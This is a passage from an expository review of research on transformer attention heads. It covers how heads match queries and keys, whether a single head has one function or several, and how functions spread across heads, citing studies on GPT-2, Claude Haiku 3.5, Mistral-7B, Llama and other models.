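A singular value decomposition uses only the weights, so it can't account for how the rest of the model uses a head's output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* instead trains a decomposition of all the weight matrices in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, splitting each matrix into a sum of rank-1 parts. Training favors decompositions in which only a few parts are needed on any given text and the model behaves the same when the others are removed, even in the most damaging combinations.

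Every match score is then a sum over pairs of one query part and one key part. Each part usually spans several heads of a layer. In the second layer, one query part and one key part are active on nearly every token, and together they raise the score most when the two tokens are close, so this pair seemed to explain why several heads attend to recent tokens. When the researchers removed the query part, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply in all the heads that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query part made no visible difference.

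The same query part also interacts with a key part for punctuation, line breaks and some common words like "the", mostly at longer distances. One query part can therefore be involved in two kinds of matching, depending on what the key contains and how far back it is. As in QK attribution, the parts explain attention scores. The evidence comes from a very small model.

### Describing heads with rules

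All these explanations concern particular matches. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, tried to describe what a head does on any text with rules that people can read. They started from autoencoder features of the head's input and output in GPT-2 small. For each output feature, they looked for three kinds of rules:

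- A skip-gram rule activates the output feature when two input features occur in the right order, such as a Canadian city followed by "speaks", which promotes "English".
- An absence rule suppresses it when some other feature is present. "Montreal" followed by "speaks" should not promote "English".
- A counting rule depends on how often a feature occurs.

To find skip-gram rules, they selected the 100 key features that most promote the output feature when attended to, then the 100 query features that best match each key feature. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs by importance on a small set of texts. To test the rules, they predicted that the output feature would be active whenever a text contained at least one of the selected pairs.

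About 100 rules were enough to describe most output features well. Some features needed only one, such as a first-layer feature that is active at "then" when "If" occurs earlier. The rules predicted less well in higher layers, possibly because the autoencoder's features are less suitable there.

Absence rules account for the competition between tokens for attention, which a list of matching pairs ignores. For example, one output feature is active at "com" after "://", at the end of a web address. If the address contains "twitter", that token matches "com" better than "://" does and draws attention away from it. The value of "twitter" doesn't contribute to the output feature, so the feature weakens. More than a quarter of the features in the first layer had such a distractor. When Friedman and colleagues added distractors to the start of other texts, the output features weakened further with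 each copy. The examples that activate a feature most strongly don't reveal this kind of rule, because none of them contain the distractor.

The test of the rules was fairly easy because it compared the texts where a feature was most active with random texts where it was inactive, and random texts rarely resemble the first group closely enough to cause false positives. The search also relied on the assumption that the feature that attracts attention is the one that provides the content. This isn't true of the rhyming head in Claude Haiku 3.5, which matches on sound but sends "line break".

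### Retraining a model to attend less

Explanations would be simpler if models attended to fewer tokens. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, retrained existing models with a gate $g_{ij}$ for every pair of positions in every head:

$$W_O \sum_{j \le i} g_{ij}\, \alpha_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad g_{ij} = 0 \text{ or } 1.$$

The probability that a gate is open depends on the query and the key. Training closes as many gates as it can while keeping the model's loss close to a target just above the original loss. Gates act after softmax, so closing one blocks a token's value without shifting that token's weight to other tokens. A head can therefore close all its gates and add nothing to the output, without needing an attention sink.

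GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections between positions, on average far less than one open connection per head and position, while its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. It also kept most of its performance on a range of standard tests.

Draye and colleagues then measured how many heads they needed to reproduce 90% of a model's preference for the right answer. When GPT-2 had to copy a sequence of letters, the retrained model needed 9 heads and the original needed 61. Across all tasks and both models, the retrained versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

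When fewer heads are involved, it is also easier to explain why each one attends where it does. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the retrained GPT-2 carry 80% of the influence from "large" to the prediction "small", compared with more than forty in the original. Features for "opposite" and "large" shape the keys of these five heads, and features related to brackets and quotation marks shape their queries.

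Draye and colleagues consider this consistent with the French example in Claude 3.5 Haiku. However, the "opposite" features whose removal changed the answer were at the query in Claude, whereas they are at the key in the retrained GPT-2. The results don't contradict each other, because the models and prompts differ. Retraining may also have changed how GPT-2 solves the task, since a model could keep nearly the same loss without keeping its original reasons for attending to a token.

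## Whether a single head has a single function

A head applies the same four matrices to every text, but it can do different things in different texts. $W_{QK}$ can hold many unrelated feature pairs, with some interference between them, and $W_{OV}$ can send different content for each pair. Researchers call a head polysemantic if it has several unrelated functions and monosemantic if it has only one.

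Names such as "induction head" usually come from experiments on one task, which can't show what else a head does. Luger and colleagues therefore looked at heads of Claude Haiku 3.5 on a broad sample of text. One head that earlier work had linked to line breaks also handles years and long words. Another, known for answering multiple-choice questions, seems to have a single function much broader than its name suggests.

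### Years, split words and newlines

The head linked to line breaks is in an early layer. At a newline, it attends to the previous newline, which helps the model work out how long the current line is. Luger and colleagues found two more patterns in the head's attention on ordinary text, both related to how the tokenizer splits text. The years 1000 to 1999 each become two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". The tokenizer also splits long words, and the head often attends from one piece to another, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

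Different tokens can produce similar queries and keys, so three patterns on a map might still come from one function. To check this, Luger and colleagues collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs where its output was largest. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The queries, keys and outputs each formed three separate clusters, one per pattern. Most of the examples they looked at also fit one of the three patterns, and the researchers are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic.

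Clusters don't prove that a head has several functions, because vectors can differ along directions that don't affect the match score. A more direct test would be to build three heads that each handle one pattern and check whether together they reproduce the original head's output. Luger and colleagues propose this test but haven't carried it out.

Even the pattern for years is hard to describe accurately from individual examples. In these, a key feature for the token "1" matched a query feature for the three digits after it, which suggested that the head works for every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried each year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Nothing in the attention patterns or feature pairs had indicated this limit.

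A head can have several functions and keep their outputs separate. A neuron in a feedforward network writes along a single direction, so later layers need other neurons to distinguish which of its functions is active. A head can write information about years along some directions and about line lengths along others, which lets later layers distinguish the two. Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether this head's outputs are separate in this way or overlap with those of other heads.

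### One function or many similar ones?

The answer-selection head helps retrieve the answer to a multiple-choice question. Moving a "correct answer" feature to another option changes the model's choice. But none of the texts that activate the head most are multiple-choice questions. The head also retrieves relevant content in sentiment classification and dialogues. In each case, a query feature for "about to produce a certain kind of content" matches a key feature that marks such content as relevant.

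The features differ from case to case. For example, the query feature for answering a multiple-choice question is never active with the key feature for sentiment. The head may therefore have one function, or many that follow the same template.

| | Year-and-newline head | Answer-selection head |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | early | middle |
| Queries, keys and outputs | three clusters each | one continuous cloud each |
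| Features that the head treats like a chosen one | for a year feature, only other year features | for "correct answer", many kinds of relevant content |
| Luger and colleagues' reading | several functions, fairly confident | probably one function, not fully convinced |

The third row is the best evidence that the answer-selection head has a single function. The head's key matrix brings together relevant-content features that are unrelated in the residual stream, and its query matrix does the same for query-side features.

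Luger and colleagues have doubts about this reading because they examined only a handful of examples and have no description of the head precise enough to test on new text. "Retrieves relevant content" would fit almost any useful attention, so a polysemantic head could appear monosemantic.

### Sorting the attention of 1,024 heads

Oskin sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B into twelve operations to find out what heads do overall. The text came from four novels, cut into 100 windows of 2,048 tokens, and the analysis covered 102,400 query positions. The sorting depended mostly on how far back the attended token was, but a few operations also depended on the token itself, for example whether it followed an earlier copy of the current token.

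About 60% of all attention went to sinks. The share was 84% in layer 2 and 35% to 39% in layers 0 and 13. But the median head put at least 90% of its attention on sinks at only 3.8% of positions. Oskin counts every newline and the first 64 positions of each window as sinks, so some of this attention may have retrieved useful content.

The table shows where the rest of the attention went.

| Attended token | Share of non-sink attention |
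|---|---|
| The current token | 7.2% |
| The previous token | 8.1% |
| 2 to 64 tokens back | 37.2% |
| Content words at least 65 tokens back | 18.4% |
| Function words and punctuation at least 65 tokens back | 17.3% |
| An earlier match for the current token, or a token next to it | 5.9% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, formatting, matching quotes and brackets | 5.8% |

About half of this attention stayed within 64 tokens (first three rows). Distant function words fit none of the twelve operations. Oskin thinks they work much like sinks, since attention to them did little to predict the next token.

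Few heads specialized in one operation. The median head's main operation accounted for only 23% of its non-sink attention, and Oskin classed 1,005 heads as diffuse and one as nearly pure. The result depends on how fine the categories are. When Oskin merged the twelve operations into four families, 191 heads counted as nearly pure, all of them attending to nearby tokens.

Oskin's conclusion that every head runs several operations at once doesn't mean that every head has several functions. The census sorts attention by position, which can hide functions or split them up. If it included the year-and-newline head, that head's attention from "776" to "1" and from "ability" to "interpret" would both count as attention to the previous token, and its attention to newlines would count as attention to a sink. A head that always attends from a pronoun to its noun would look diffuse, because the noun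 can be 3 or 300 tokens back.

Oskin examined 16 heads in the middle and later layers more closely and found behavior that such categories miss. These heads attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token, and the model often predicts the word that followed it there. A simple rule would select the occurrence where the most preceding tokens also match. The heads selected the same occurrence as this rule only about half the time. In about a tenth of cases only the heads were right, and the occurrence they selected usually shared no preceding token with the current text. For example, the model completed "to pay the" with "coach", which had followed "to tell the" earlier in the same scene.

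The same heads also respond to exact repetition. Thirteen of the 16 were selected whichever half of the novels Oskin used, and all 13 attended more strongly when a longer run of tokens matched. One of them gave a token 21 times the usual attention at that distance when the one token before it matched, and 176 times when the two tokens before it matched. Matching repeated phrases and matching scenes could be two functions, or both could be part of finding the most relevant earlier passage. Oskin didn't remove any of these heads, so the census can't show which explanation is right.

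### Does one function span several heads?

A function can also be larger than a head. Jermyn and colleagues tested this in an 18-layer model with multi-token transcoders, which describe an attention layer as a large set of features that move between positions. An encoder first determines which features are active at each position. Each feature $f$ then moves to later positions according to its own mix of the attention patterns $A^{(h)}$ of the layer's heads:

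$$A^{(f)} = \sum_h c_{fh}\, A^{(h)}.$$

Finally, a decoder adds the feature's output at the positions where the feature arrives. Training adjusts the encoder, the mixing weights $c_{fh}$ and the decoder so that as few active features as possible reproduce the layer's output.

If each function belonged to a single head, each feature would need only one attention pattern. Jermyn and colleagues therefore trained a second version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed 2 to 4 times as many active features to reach the same error as the first. Its features also looked worse and more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

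They regard this as moderate evidence for attention superposition, the idea that a layer spreads its functions over overlapping sets of heads. But in this comparison, a feature that can mix patterns has more freedom than one that can't, so it might fit the layer better even if the model doesn't use those mixtures as units.

Features for induction relied mainly on heads already known as induction heads, and many had nearly identical mixes of heads. Features with the same mix share an attention pattern and differ only in what they send. Groups of these features ranged smoothly in size. Jermyn and colleagues had thought there might be two kinds, small groups that each send one thing and large groups that copy a lot of information, but no clear line separated them.

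Functions may also span layers. A sparse autoencoder trained on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders, one for each layer, with the same error. But heads in both layers read from the same residual stream, so their values could overlap even if the heads have different functions.

### Are matching and sending coupled?

Where a head attends and what it sends depend on separate matrices, but training could still pair certain matches between tokens with certain content. Jermyn and colleagues reasoned that, if so, features learned together with how heads move them should describe a layer better than features learned from content alone. They first compared transcoder features with ordinary autoencoder features, each moved by the head that carried it most in a given text. The transcoder features looked somewhat cleaner,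 "but not hugely so".

In a second comparison, the features were learned from content alone, and then only the movement was trained, with one head per feature. These features were much harder to interpret than those of the single-head transcoder. They gave a slightly better description when few features were active and the error was high. Otherwise, their description was equally good or much worse.

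Jermyn and colleagues conclude that matching and sending are probably coupled, though they call the first comparison weak evidence. They also ask readers to treat the whole study like preliminary experiments a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

### Units smaller than a head

Another method replaces an attention layer with thousands of small heads that each write along a single direction. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained about 6,000 such units for each layer of Pythia-160M, which has 12 heads per layer, and allowed only 64 to be active at a time. About a quarter of the units corresponded to several original heads. For example, one unit performs induction only for the word "you", and its function is split almost equally between two heads of layer 5 that also perform induction in general.

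In Llama-3.1-8B, the units can be very specific. For the prompt "36+62=", three of them carry information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, and 36 is the only number that fits all three.

These units may be smaller than the model's real functions. Luger and colleagues point out that a unit with one output direction can't copy arbitrary tokens, so the method has to split general copying into many units. An induction unit for "you" could therefore be part of a single function that copies any word.

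### One query-key pair in several heads

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* provides the clearest evidence that a function spans several heads, because it reports the effects of changing the model. In the second layer of its four-layer model, the query part and the key part that direct attention to recent tokens both extend over several heads. Removing the query part sharply reduced this attention in several heads. Removing only the two parts' joint contribution to the match scores destroyed it in every head that had given recent tokens a moderate or large share of its attention.

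Head 1 is the layer's clearest previous-token head, but it gives only about 60% of its attention to the previous token. It also attends to punctuation and newlines, using the same query part but a different key part. Head 1 therefore has several functions, and other heads in the layer also contribute to previous-token attention.

The model may use several heads to read from the previous token because together they can send more information about it than would fit into one head's value vector. The heads read from mostly different directions, with about as much overlap as random matrices would have, or less, though the researchers consider this evidence weak.

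Some functions are more concentrated in a single head. One pair of parts, which attends from verbs such as "is" to an earlier "it", acts mainly in head 3 and slightly in head 5. It is imprecise and sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

Luger and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that they knew of no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model. An example would have to be a function that is hard to recognize in any one head and becomes clear only when several heads are viewed together. Previous-token attention doesn't qualify, because it is visible in each head separately. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also doesn't use the word "superposition" for this case, reserving it for layers that perform more computations than they have heads.

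### How predictable heads are on ordinary text

Another way to study heads without choosing a task is to measure how much their output depends on context. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, predicted each head's output from averages. For every pair of common tokens, they measured the head's average attention from one to the other when both are present. For a new text, they rescaled these averages to sum to one and combined them with each token's average value.

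Suppose a head at "said" gives, on average, 0.3 of its attention to "he" and 0.1 to "the". If these were the only tokens available, the predicted weights would be 0.75 and 0.25. The prediction depends on which tokens are in the text, but not on their arrangement or their meaning in context.

Adler and colleagues ranked the 144 heads of GPT-2 small by how far their actual output differed from this prediction, after averaging both over about 2 million tokens of web text. The 20 least predictable heads fell into five groups:

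| Group | Heads in the top 20 |
|---|---|
| Heads that send the position of the attended token | 5 |
| Name movers and their backups, which copy the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John | 5 |
| Heads that seem to send content such as the document's topic | 4 |
| Induction heads | 3 |
| Heads that remain unexplained | 3 |

The four content heads were new, and Adler and colleagues don't claim to have described them completely. For one head, they decoded the eight outputs that differed most from the prediction, and all eight pointed to the document's topic.

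Previous-token heads were among the most predictable. In a single text the prediction for such a head is poor, because the head puts nearly all its attention on one token while the prediction spreads it out. But these errors cancel over many texts, and averages over pairs of tokens already reflect patterns such as "York" often following "New". Those averages can't predict which token an induction head attends to, because that depends on what came earlier in the text.

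The ranking therefore doesn't measure how many functions a head has. A head that only attends to the previous token and a head that only performs induction each have one function, but they would be at opposite ends of the ranking.

The same study shows that two methods can identify different heads for the same task. Researchers can add up the outputs of selected heads on examples such as "hot: cold" and insert the sum into another prompt, which makes the model give antonyms. Adler and colleagues selected ten heads of Gemma-2-2B by how far each head departed from its average behavior. They compared these with ten chosen by an earlier method, which measures how much each head helps restore the right answer in a corrupted prompt.

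For antonyms, the two sets shared only two heads, but with the better of two ways of combining the heads' outputs, one set produced the right antonym 79% of the time and the other 82%. For capital cities, the set selected by the earlier method succeeded 91% of the time and the other set 1%. A list of "antonym heads" would therefore depend on the method used to find them and could leave out other heads that work nearly as well.

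### What labels can say

*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) argues that giving heads discrete names classifies them crudely and obscures how they are related. It also argues that no name can fully fit a polysemantic head, which has several functions. It cites the example of "successor heads", which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", but also copy tokens, help with acronyms and favor larger numbers in comparisons.

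*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes that removing a head that has several functions disrupts all of them, so removal shows that the head matters but not which function the model needed.

*Head Pursuit* (2025) reports that heads in language models often specialize in producing tokens from narrow semantic areas. This finding concerns a head's output, and a head that produces tokens from one area could still attend to tokens for several reasons. Maka and colleagues found that heads in translation models appear to have specific functions, but that some attended to more than one relation or improved accuracy on more than one.

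Researchers usually label a head an "induction head" based on a score. They repeat a sequence of random tokens and measure how much attention the head gives, from each token in the second copy, to the token that followed it in the first. One head in GPT-2 small scores 0.93, which is good evidence that it can perform induction. But the score doesn't measure what the head does in text without repetition. In Oskin's novels, the tokens that an induction head would attend to received only about 3% of non-sink attention over all heads. The score also misses induction by rhyme or translation, because it counts only exact repeats.

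Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small scores 0.45. Other researchers have called it a name mover, because it copies names, and a letter mover, because it helps form acronyms. These may be three functions, or three cases of copying whatever the context makes relevant. The same uncertainty applies to the answer-selection head.

The label "retrieval head" describes a head's average behavior, and that average is stable during further training. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed a model through additional training on long texts. Of the 30 heads with the highest retrieval scores, 24 stayed in the top 30 during the first 20 billion tokens. After that, more than 93% stayed from one stage to the next.

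The heads that retrieve a particular token vary much more. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, hid a passage in a long text and had models repeat it. They counted a head as retrieving at a step if the token it weighted most was in the passage and was the token the model produced next. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of about 13 of the 1,024 heads met this definition at each step, but 238 met it at least once.

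Lin and colleagues compared the heads active at each step with the 20 best on average by dividing the number of heads in both sets by the number in at least one. The result averaged 0.35, and the maximum possible was 0.65 (13/20) because one set had 13 heads and the other had 20. A value of 0.35 means that roughly 8 or 9 of the 13 active heads were in the top 20, so the usual retrieval heads still did much of the retrieval.

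Lin and colleagues found that disabling the heads active at each step hurt retrieval far more than disabling the same number of top-ranked heads. Disabling 20 of the active heads cut accuracy from 100% to zero, although other top-ranked heads started to retrieve in their place. Part of this difference is expected, because the researchers chose heads that had just attended to the right token. Still, the test shows that a fixed list of retrieval heads leaves out heads that the model needs for particular tokens.
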